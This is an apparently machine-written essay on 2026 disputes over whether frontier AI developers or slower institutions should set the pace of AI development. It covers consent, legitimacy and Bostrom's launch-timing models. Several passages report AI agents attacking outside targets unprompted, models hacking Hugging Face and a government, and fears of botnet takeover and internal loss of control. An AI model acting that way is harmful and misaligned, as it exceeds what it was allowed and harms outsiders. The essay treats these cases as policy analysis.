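# Should the fastest AI developers decide for everyone? Speed, delay and the case for slower institutions

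## The question and the dispute of 2026

A company has trained an AI model that can do much of the work of building the company's next model. Its managers may put the model to that work as soon as they agree among themselves, without approval from a legislature, regulator or court. If the work goes well, the next model arrives months sooner, and its benefits and dangers affect people who had no part in the decision. In 2026 a public dispute broke out over whether a handful of companies should go on making such choices alone or should have to wait for slower institutions.

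The companies in question are *frontier developers*, which build AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A *governance institution* is a body or procedure outside the developer that can set or enforce rules for it, such as a legislature, regulator, court, treaty body, or citizens' assembly in which a random sample of the public deliberates. A company's own safety committee does not count, because the company can overrule it.

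*Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same in turn. The opening case is an early form, with people still in charge of the project. Some researchers expect the process to end in *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

People who want to slow AI development propose different ways to do it. A *pause* is a halt to some or all frontier development for a fixed or open period. *Pacing* means deliberately slowing capability gains while development continues. Suppose a developer would otherwise reach some level of capability in twelve months. Under pacing, it might take twenty-four months, training and testing models throughout. Under a six-month pause, it would stop, then resume at its old speed and reach that level in eighteen months.

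Technology tends to change faster than the law and institutions meant to govern it. Scholars call this the *pacing problem*. *The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026) traces the idea to David Collingridge's 1980 work and later work by Marchant and colleagues. Collingridge's dilemma is that people cannot foresee a technology's effects early on, when they could still change its course. By the time the effects are plain, the technology is so entrenched that it is too hard to change.

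Recursive self-improvement would make the pacing problem worse. Suppose a law takes two years from first draft to entry into force. If AI doubled the speed of AI research at the start of that period, the technology would advance as much in those two years as it previously would have in four. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei had this mismatch in mind when he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to greet another tree. He also grants that law-making is often slow for good reasons. Hearings, votes and appeals take time because they let people who would lose out under a rule object to it.

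### Two arguments

The case for making developers wait runs as follows.

1. The next generations of AI will affect nearly everyone, including people who never use them and cannot opt out.
2. People whom a decision affects that deeply should have some say in it.
3. Building a system first takes skill and money. It gives the builder no standing to decide for others.
4. Governance institutions can give those people a say, though slowly. A developer acting alone does not.
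5. Having that say is worth what the waiting costs.

Therefore developers should wait for governance institutions before they take steps of this size.

The case against waiting starts from the losses.

1. AI could cure diseases and raise incomes, so people lose health, money and sometimes their lives while institutions deliberate.
2. Rivals do not wait. A developer or country that stops to deliberate may hand the decision to a competitor that cares less about the public.
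3. Institutions fail too. Legislatures deadlock, companies capture regulators, and rules outlive the technology they were written for.
4. The time that delay buys may therefore bring no better decision to set against the losses.

Therefore delay may leave people worse off, including the people it was supposed to protect.

A person can accept most of both lists and believe, for example, that speed doesn't qualify a developer to decide for everyone and also that legislatures deadlock. The dispute is over whether giving people a say is worth what is lost by waiting. Much of that is a matter of quantities: how many lives a year of delay would lose, how probable a catastrophe is, how far the leader is ahead of its nearest rival, and how often slow institutions have got such decisions right.

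Quantities can settle at most part of the dispute. The case against waiting is about outcomes, but the case for waiting is partly about *legitimacy*, the standing that makes a decision binding on people who disagree with it. A company could choose well without having had the right to choose. Legitimacy is also a problem for defenders of institutions, because showing that developers lack it does not show that any particular legislature has it. The US Congress, for example, answers to American voters, but the systems it might regulate also affect people in Lagos and Jakarta.

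Unlike the other claims, the claim about rivals can support either side. If every developer refuses to wait because the others will not, they may all go faster than any of them wants to. The employees who opened the year's dispute started from this problem.

### The employees' statement of July

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies released *Pacing the Frontier*, a short public statement. Its signatories wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time". Yet each company and each country faces intense pressure not to slow down on its own, and the world lacks the tools to slow down together. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international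 effort to build technical and institutional tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The request is narrow. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that day that the signatories wanted the option of a slowdown to be available later, in case the technology advances faster than its builders can handle, and were not asking for one in July 2026. The request concerns the pace of automated AI development and leaves most uses of AI alone. It does not settle who would operate the tools or what event would justify using them, so a person could sign it whether they believed companies should keep the final word or lose it.

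Stan counted 1,134 signatures on the first day, and the statement's page later listed 1,171. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads work on AI safety at Google. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies.

The signatories have an unusually close view of the technology, and some of them direct the research they are worried about, so the statement is good evidence that the worry is real inside the companies. It is weaker evidence of what the typical employee thinks, since people chose whether to sign, and signing required little of them because the request was for the government to act first. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, seems to have noticed this. In a personal comment under *Pacing the Frontier*, he wrote that he would also like the labs to start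 designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. In another comment, Leo Gao of OpenAI described a race that no single actor is willing to leave unilaterally, and concluded that everyone must coordinate to slow it. An opponent of waiting could accept Gao's description in full and still conclude that the sensible course is to try to win the race.

### Amodei's essay of September

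By early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, had told the BBC that without a slowdown there was a strong chance of everyone dying in the immediate future, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further than the employees who had asked in July for an option to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called on companies to start slowing the improvement of their models' capabilities. Training and technical progress would continue, he wrote, but developers would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

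Amodei had changed his mind for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing far faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own next generation. Second, a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked outside targets without being instructed to. He worried that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm, no better behaved, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is one executive's forecast and may be wrong, but if it is even roughly right, most legislatures could not pass a law in time.

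In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Amodei thinks the letter made little sense at the time, because researchers could have done little with the pause. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, so researchers had almost no serious failures to study. He compares it to investigating human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show such failures, and he believes that an extra year or two of work on them, before capability reaches critical levels, would greatly reduce the risk of a disaster.

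This explains why laboratories could use extra time better now than three years ago, but not why governments could. A regulator needs staff, legal powers and some practice, and a state can begin to provide these whether or not current models are dangerous. A three-year head start on that work would have been valuable in September 2026. Amodei also says that pacing would give the public more time to deliberate about how society uses AI, which was equally true in 2023.

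His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives a team of outside examiners ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once, and Amodei asked governments to require it of other developers.
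- **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Under the first step alone, the company in the opening case could still put its model to work on a successor. An outsider would know about it and could report it, but the evaluators' role, as Amodei lists it, includes no power to refuse. Amodei cites bank supervision, where officials sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Dave Karpf, who has long written about technology executives' manifestos, answers in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties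 back them. He also questions Amodei's motives, pointing out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Such a motive does not make the proposal wrong, but it is a reason to prefer the parts that outsiders can enforce.

Amodei does take the harm of delay into account. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he mentions that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. Three days after the essay, he gave a reason to think that slowing down would forfeit less than it seems. 虎嗅网's *三位AI巨头CEO同台辩论* (2026), a Chinese report on the Dreamforce business conference in San Francisco, has him saying that even if models stopped improving, businesses had so far tapped only 5 to 10 per cent of their value. That is a fair point about office software, but it applies less to medicine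 if the cures depend on capabilities that no model yet has.

### Agreement and refusal

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, publicly agreed with Amodei within a day. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, wrote that the essay pointed towards the right path, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). How much they agreed on is less clear. 虎嗅网 reports that Altman, speaking at Dreamforce, called it dangerous for a company to say it will slow down only if its competitors do, because safety is each company's own duty. Amodei's second step, by contrast, depends on coordination. According to the same report, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been in private talks for weeks and are discussing a standing industry safety body. Such a body might restrain its members, but the companies would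 still make the decision.

President Trump refused the next day. He told reporters at his golf resort in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it there, because "whoever wins with AI wins". Superville and Tang (2026) add in the Associated Press report *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that he conceded a need for some regulation, gave no specifics, and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" raising things that would not happen. By 14 September he was calling attempts to limit AI a "sick conspiracy" and describing himself as the only guardrail AI needed, according to The Irish Times' *Donald Trump says attempts to limit artificial intelligence* (2026). Two weeks later, however, he announced an accord on internal and external reviews, according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI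 development* (2026).

Trump was making two separate claims, one about whether the dangers are real and one about China. China is irrelevant if the dangers are imaginary, and if they are real, a lead over China does not keep an American company's systems under that company's control. His alternative to slow institutions was one office-holder's discretion, rather than the market or the developers' own judgement. That discretion is fast, but nobody outside the White House can easily check it.

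Critics of institutions could point to Congress. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, wanted "some guardrails" and one big meeting with industry leaders. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, wanted decisive action and complained that members had gone home for the rest of September. Neither offered concrete steps, Superville and Tang note, and even narrow attempts at rules had failed over the years.

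David Sacks, a technology investor who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, replied more sharply that Amodei and the others set the pace themselves and could slow down whenever they liked. In a post quoted by Superville and Tang, he wrote that if they did not want superintelligence, the easiest course was to "agree not to build it". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he wanted product liability, not a system of official approvals, to discipline AI companies. In a Bloomberg interview summarised in 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), he said companies should not use safety to bargain for exemptions from antitrust law, which forbids competitors to restrain trade together. He was open to standards for transparency and audits, provided the auditors were truly independent.

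Sacks is right that a worried developer can slow down without permission. His reply works less well for a group, because antitrust law may prohibit the kind of agreement his post mentions. Within days, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an unlawful agreement to slow AI. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint draws on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. The administration had dismissed the companies' request for an exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Liability is also limited because it applies after the harm, and a company has less reason to fear it if the disaster it expects is too large for it to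 pay for.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, spoke at Dreamforce on the same day as Amodei and told the industry to run as fast as it could. "We don't need any new laws," he said (Stanciuc, 2026, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). He repeated the case for speed in CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* (2026). Huang treats safety as an engineering problem, so a company that doubts its system should fix it before release. In August he had said that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) compares that remark with his September estimate that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 is zero. Nvidia sells the chips that frontier developers buy, so a slowdown would cost it money. The larger weakness in his position is that holding back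 a release protects customers, but in the opening case the company is already using the unreleased model internally, and any danger would start there.

The Chinese government objected to a different part of the essay. Amodei had written that global pacing would require China's cooperation. He had also written that a Chinese lead would pose grave danger, and had urged Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). On 14 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance, and called for open and inclusive development (Xinhua, 2026, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance*). The state-run *Global Times* called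 the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI.

None of this means China has refused to slow down. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) also notes that the head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described Beijing's difficulty to the Associated Press by asking what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States wants China's help while restricting its access to computing power. Amodei's plan needs an answer, because the chip controls that protect the American lead during a slowdown also give China a reason not to join.

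## Who has the right to decide: the moral and political arguments

The dispute of September 2026 mixed up the question of who may decide how fast AI develops with the question of which speed is best. Whoever has the right to decide may not choose the best speed. Amodei, whom no voter chose, called for caution. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) reports that President Trump, who won an election, threatened frontier developers with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow down. A threat on social media is a poor example of democratic procedure, so suppose instead that Congress had held hearings, listened to objections and passed a law to speed AI up. A legitimate body would then have chosen speed, while the call for caution would still have come from an executive with no public authority to set the pace for everyone.

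People who want democratic control because they expect it to slow AI down may be disappointed. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), which considers whether a superintelligence could rightly govern people, makes the converse point that producing better policies does not give a ruler the right to rule.

Some 68,000 people signed the Statement on Superintelligence in late 2025. They want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in", as *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) quotes the statement. Even if scientists agreed that it was safe, the ban would stay in place if the public did not want superintelligence.

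### Risk without consent

The most direct complaint against the fastest developers is that they endanger people who never agreed to the risk. The journalist Garrison Lovely writes that Amodei pursued the technology while believing that it threatened human extinction, and so gambled with everyone's lives without their consent (Lovely, 2026, *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*). William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, proposes a less absolute rule, that people should not impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit (Saunders, *Principles for the AGI Race*).

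Philosophers have found it hard to define a right against risk. Sven Ove Hansson's entry on risk in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a question from Robert Nozick: if harming someone would violate their rights, how small a chance of harming them would also violate their rights? The answer cannot be any chance at all. Everyone who drives through a town slightly raises the chance that a resident dies, so under that rule each resident could forbid all the others to drive, and people would block one another's most ordinary activities.

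Holm (2016), in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, examines two ways to keep a right against risk from forbidding almost every action. The first is to set a threshold below which a risk violates nobody's rights. Nozick doubted that this fits a tradition in which stealing even a pin counts as a violation. The second is to let people sometimes override the right, provided they compensate those they expose to the risk. Insurance provides this compensation tolerably well for car accidents, but it can't for extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or be paid.

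Hansson prefers the idea of a fair exchange, in which exposing someone to a risk can be acceptable if it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. For example, one person may drive and endanger a neighbour because the neighbour may do the same in return. A farmer in Kenya poses no comparable danger to Anthropic's staff, so the farmer would have to get something else in return, such as better medicine or higher crop yields. That might be a good exchange for the farmer, who currently has no way to negotiate it or to check that Anthropic delivers.

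The consent argument is more defensible in this form because it no longer gives every person on Earth a veto. It still depends on the size of the risk. A 1 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which is not negligible by any sensible threshold. If Huang is right that the risk is zero, the argument does not apply.

A developer can rightly reply that people consent to some risks by using the product. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, separates individual risks, which people more or less choose, such as those of eating saturated fat, from societal risks, which others tend to impose on them, such as those of a liquefied gas plant. Bad advice from a chatbot is mostly an individual risk, but an AI agent that attacks outsiders is a societal one. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*, reports that OpenAI's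 models have hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and the Australian government. People don't consent to such attacks by opening a ChatGPT account. When a company uses an unreleased model to build its successor, there are no customers yet whose consent could count.

Waiting also harms people who were never asked, and this objection is harder to answer. Suppose AI would help find a cure by 2030 at full speed and by 2032 under pacing. The patients who die in between did not consent to pacing. Poor people would also wait longer for cheap medical advice or tutoring. When a company slows itself down, failing to provide a benefit seems less serious than imposing a danger, since a company that never looks for a cure wrongs nobody. But a government that forbids the search keeps patients from a treatment, and it owes them a justification too.

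A legislature can also end a mistaken delay, whereas extinction is permanent. But ending the delay would come too late for patients who had died during it. Comparing the two losses is partly a matter of arithmetic, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom has attempted.

In an October interview with Politico, Altman argued that shutting people out of AI's benefits, and out of control over their own future, is another way for things to go horribly wrong. He said the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and for "people having the agency". He would refuse a guarantee of no major hacks, scams or misuse if it required severe limits on access, because he expects people to do far more good than harm with AI. He also rejected the idea that one laboratory should hold AI and share out the gains, calling it "a completely unacceptable trade-off" (Stanciuc, 2026,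 *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*). An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company's proposed rules would apply only to frontier models.

Altman would accept "bounded risks" that people understand but not catastrophic ones, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, which is a more limited position than the headlines suggested. Few of his critics would object to that principle, but they do object to OpenAI deciding which of its own risks are bounded. Austin replies that nobody elected Altman to make the trade, and that most people would refuse it if they had a say. The agency Altman describes is also narrower than it sounds, because a ChatGPT user can decide what to ask the model but has no influence over whether OpenAI trains the next one.

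### A say for those affected

Even if unanimous consent is impossible, people might still be entitled to some influence. The all-affected principle in political philosophy holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. It comes from a maxim of Roman law that what touches all must have the approval of all. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, explains its appeal by arguing that having a say lets people manage the risks in their lives together, rather than being subject to forces they barely control.

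*The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) introduces the principle with a case from Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*. A billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, which gives some countries a milder climate and others worse storms. Texas does not care, and the US government is too dysfunctional to notice. Fung and Gray ask whether the people harmed elsewhere should have a say even if a well-run United States approved of the project. In the novel, one country sends soldiers because it has no peaceful way to be heard. The case closely resembles that of frontier AI, where the home government is also inattentive.

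The all-affected principle causes problems when applied exactly. The political scientist Robert Dahl, often credited with its modern form, thought it probably the best general principle of inclusion available, but he also listed its odd results. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in US elections because the outcome mattered so much to them. Robert Goodin accepts this implication and would give everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on any decision that might possibly affect them. The critique *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but that it makes the principle useless for its original purpose of drawing boundaries between electorates.

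The critique also points out that if people earn a vote by having interests at stake, it is not obvious that votes should be equal. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby consider weighting each vote by how much the decision affects the voter. They also discuss giving everyone the same total voting power and letting them use more of it on the decisions they care about. Either scheme could help the case for speed. A patient whose only hope is an undiscovered drug has an enormous stake in fast progress, and under proportional weighting would outvote several healthy people who are mildly uneasy about AI. But if everyone's life is at stake, the healthy have a very large interest too. Even after the principle has settled who should take part, the result depends on what the participants believe about the risk.

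Fung and Gray count several things besides a vote as influence, including the right to speak at a hearing, union representation, and a legal duty on the decision-maker to review how a decision affects others. In their most modest use of the principle, harm to people who have no influence over a decision is a sign that something may be wrong and that someone should investigate. A developer could meet a duty of review in weeks, by publishing how it expects its next model to affect outsiders and answering their objections. It would then learn some of what affected people know and it does not, which is part of the practical value of participation. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) adds that open procedures let people contest outcomes and demand reasons, and treats such procedures as limits on what anyone may do, which efficiency cannot outweigh. A duty to publish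 and reply would still leave the developer free to go ahead.

People who build technology can reply that nobody voted on the printing press, the car or the internet, so an objection to frontier AI based on the lack of a vote would also apply to most modern technology. Lovely maintains that a truly democratic process would begin by asking whether to build AI that can replace human labour at all, and that no public would say yes. Requiring this kind of public approval for every invention would have stopped many that people are now glad to have.

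The retort is weaker against the narrower claim that the public should have a say before a company takes a step that might be impossible to reverse. Societies mostly let inventors go ahead, then make rules when they see the damage, which is reasonable if the damage is limited and the rules can still work. But an irreversible step may leave the public no later chance to object. The all-affected principle is therefore a weak argument for a referendum on each new chatbot, but a much stronger one for requiring outside permission before a company hands its research to AI systems that it may be unable to control. Lovely compares Amodei to an entrepreneur who is the first to develop nuclear weapons and is merely open to governments having a say in their use. The comparison supports public control of such a technology, but the atomic bomb is an awkward precedent for public consent, because an elected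 government built it in secret and used it without asking the voters.

National governments also fail the all-affected test. Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population, so if Congress took the decision away from a few executives, about 96 per cent of those affected would still have no vote. Congress might even choose speed because Americans would get the benefits while others bore much of the risk. This is a good reason to include other countries, but it does little to justify leaving the decision with the company, because no country's voters elect its chief executive.

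### What a race selects for

Building a model first is mainly evidence of speed, so it gives little support to a developer's claim that it should decide because it understands the technology best. Suppose two equally able companies each need twelve months to build the next model, and one spends another three months checking whether the model deceives its testers. The company that skips the checks finishes first and chooses what happens next. With ten companies in the race, the winner is likely to be even less cautious, so the average developer's caution offers no protection. The unilateralist's curse, the tendency for the most optimistic of several actors to be the one who goes ahead, makes this worse.

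Saunders also thinks, for a psychological reason, that people who have spent years building something and making it safe cannot be trusted to think critically about how it might go wrong. It is hard, he argues, to keep both thoughts in mind at once, and this applies to conscientious staff as much as to reckless ones. He would never leave such a decision solely to people with vast sums or power at stake, and would include at least some people with no conflict of interest.

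James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, is more suspicious of executives who warn of catastrophe while racing to build the technology they warn about. He argues that they have cast themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that requires huge investment, minimal regulation and concentrated power (O'Sullivan, 2025, *The Politics Of Superintelligence*). This fits some of the industry better than the rest. Amodei, for example, has asked for a regulator that could block a model's release, which is more than minimal regulation. The executives' warnings could also still be true even if they benefit from giving them.

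In defence of the fastest developers, speed and skill go together to some extent. The company with the best model probably has some of the best researchers, and they have seen failures that no legislator has. Anthropic's position is a counterexample to the crude version of the argument against them, since a leading developer has called for everyone to slow down. But the researchers mainly know how the systems behave. How much danger a population should accept for a given benefit is a different kind of question, and training models quickly doesn't make anyone better at answering it.

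People have long disagreed about whether experts should answer such questions at all. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) describes this disagreement over the values that AI systems should follow, which either specialists in ethics or everyone affected could choose. According to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that a diverse group deliberating together outperforms individual experts, however capable. If she is right, who decides does affect how good the decision is. But her argument requires actual deliberation, which a party-line vote in Congress does not involve. Elections also have a selection problem of their own, because they reward skill at winning elections. The race argument is a reason to distrust the developers' judgement, but it does not show whether politicians would judge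 better.

### Removing the people who decide

Even people with good judgment make mistakes, so it matters whether anyone can stop or replace them. Voters can remove a legislator but not the head of OpenAI, who answers to a board, investors and the courts. For Austin, the neglected issue of the year is that a handful of executives and officials make decisions for everyone in private meetings, without the public, while Congress passes no law. Austin argues that any legitimate arrangement must at least be representative, transparent and accountable.

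The industry's own plans fall short of that standard. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they say is modelled on FINRA, American brokers' self-regulatory body. Austin objects that self-regulation works for brokers only because a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA. No agency oversees the new authority in the same way.

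Karpf reaches a similar conclusion about Amodei's embedded evaluators. He grants that Amodei means what he says, but expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If Anthropic's backers pay them what Anthropic pays its engineers, they depend on the people they are checking. If they earn a fifth of that for similar work at the next desk, they will eventually apply to join the company. He expects the result to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

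Karpf predicts this from incentives and offers no evidence that it has happened at Anthropic. It is still a strong objection to evaluators whom the company can dismiss at will. The objection is weaker against the mandatory version that Amodei also asked governments to adopt, provided the law guarantees the evaluators independent pay and lets them invoke real penalties.

Openness does not solve the problem either. Anthropic publishes a long document it calls a constitution, about the values its model Claude should hold. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) praises the document's thoughtfulness but argues that transparency and hard work are no substitute for democratic authorisation. Anthropic once had about 1,000 Americans help draft such principles. They could say how they would adjust the model, but nobody asked them whether it should exist. Lovely notes that a company that asks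 for public input also decides whether to use it.

*Is Anyone in Control of AI?* (Rhodes, 2026) describes companies that say only government can slow them down and a government that says the market will set the pace, while both cite the race with China. When both deny being in control, the public has nobody to hold to account.

Giving control to government is also dangerous, and Austin provides some of the best evidence. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, attended the signing of the White House accord on AI safety and revealed an investigation of several signatories the next morning. Days later, Trump appointed him to the task force that manages relations with those companies. In Austin's reading, the administration can approve self-regulation it likes and save antitrust enforcement for coordination it dislikes, including a slowdown. Presidential elections are also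 held only every four years, so they cannot remove anyone in time to prevent what Amodei feared in September, which concerned the next six to twelve months.

Amodei told CBS in September that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could. He preferred some form of joint oversight by several elected governments, which he called "the work of years". Lovely compares this timeline with Amodei's forecast that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2027. If it did arrive that soon, the decisions that most need democratic control would be made before that control was in place.

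The philosopher Will MacAskill argues for a coalition of democracies in an interview with Robert Wiblin. Any one democracy has a reasonable chance of turning authoritarian, he says, but several are unlikely all to do so. If each of five members had an independent one-in-ten chance, the chance of all five turning authoritarian would be one in 100,000. The true figure would be higher, because real democracies influence one another and can decline together. A coalition can also fail when only its strongest member turns authoritarian, if that member holds the computers.

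Some people who fear AI go further and argue that no single group can be trusted with humanity's future. They think a successful company, the US government and the Chinese government are all unfit to control a superintelligence, because each would build a future that many other people would hate. They want an international ban on superintelligence and slower routes to the same benefits. Others reply that a superintelligence could create such abundance that even a mildly benevolent owner would give everyone a good life, though the public would have to gamble on the owner's character.

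To enforce the ban, some states would have to inspect data centres and punish violators, which would again give great power to one part of humanity. The remaining option is to divide the power, so that a developer needs a regulator's permission, a court can overrule the regulator, and other countries can inspect both the developer and the regulator. Each of these checks makes abuse harder but takes time.

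## Models of what delay costs and saves

Every check on a developer's power takes time, and about 170,000 people die each day. If superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, a year of hearings and inspections would mean losing people who could have been saved. The year could also save lives if it made a disastrous launch less likely. Philosophers and economists have built formal models of this trade-off. The models don't settle who has the right to decide, but they show how dangerous a person must think AI is, and how useful they must think the extra time would be, for waiting to be worthwhile.

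The *catastrophe probability* is the chance that launching a very advanced AI system kills or permanently disempowers humanity. How bad that would be depends partly on whose interests count. On a *person-affecting view*, the only people who count are those who exist now or will exist anyway. On an *impersonal view*, possible future people count too, whether or not they come to exist.

### Launch now or never

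Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal one for later work. Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient than like Russian roulette, the comparison often made by writers who fear it. A person who refuses to play roulette is safe, whereas nearly everyone alive today will die within some decades if nothing changes.

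His simplest model allows two choices, launching superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine will hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent, which gives an average of about 1,400 more years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a catastrophe probability of x, launching raises average life expectancy if

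(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds as long as x is below about 97 per cent. At exactly 97 per cent, launching gives people an average of 42 years, which combines a 3 per cent chance of a very long life with a 97 per cent chance of immediate death.

The general condition is

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly risk of death before superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5 per cent) and m₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch (1/1,400). The quality of a year of life is q₀ before the launch and q₁ after it. If people could expect to live only 60 more years after a launch, with the same quality of life as now, the threshold would fall to 33 per cent. If those years were twice as good, it would be 67 per cent. The 97 per cent figure therefore depends on the assumption that superintelligence would nearly abolish ageing.

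### Waiting for a safer launch

A developer or government could also launch later. Suppose safety research removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk every year. Waiting then makes the launch safer, but in Bostrom's model 2.5 per cent of people die in each year of waiting. The wait that gives the longest average life is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the catastrophe probability today and r is the rate at which it falls. (If research removes a fraction g each year, r is −ln(1 − g).) When the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. For a catastrophe probability that starts at 50 per cent, the formula gives these results:

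| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The longest waits are in the middle of the table, because a short wait is enough when research goes very fast, and when it achieves almost nothing, people die waiting for little gain in safety. Uncomfortably, the less progress researchers make on safety, the higher the risk at which launching is optimal under the formula. With progress of 5 per cent a year, it is optimal to launch even with nearly a one-in-three chance of killing everyone.

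Bostrom then considers that people may care less about distant years. With a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the 8.8-year wait in the table grows to about 15 years, because the distant centuries that a launch might bring are worth less. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait shrinks to about 6 years, since each year of waiting postpones something better. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them on the spot, so he also lets each additional year be worth slightly less than the one before, which lengthens the waits somewhat.

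A more realistic version of the model separates the time until superintelligence is technically possible from any pause between having it and deploying it widely. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest at the start of that pause, when researchers can study the real system and use it in their work. He assumes some weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress before the easy problems run out. Under these assumptions, the best pause is usually a few months or a few years. In some scenarios, reaching the capability sooner than planned is even better, because this productive period starts earlier. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach the capability quickly and then take more time over deployment.

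The advice to pause before releasing a system depends on the danger beginning at launch. In Bostrom's model, a developer can keep a finished system in the laboratory and examine it without risking a catastrophe. A pause at that stage does little about danger that starts inside the company, and the same is true of Huang's advice to fix a system before releasing it.

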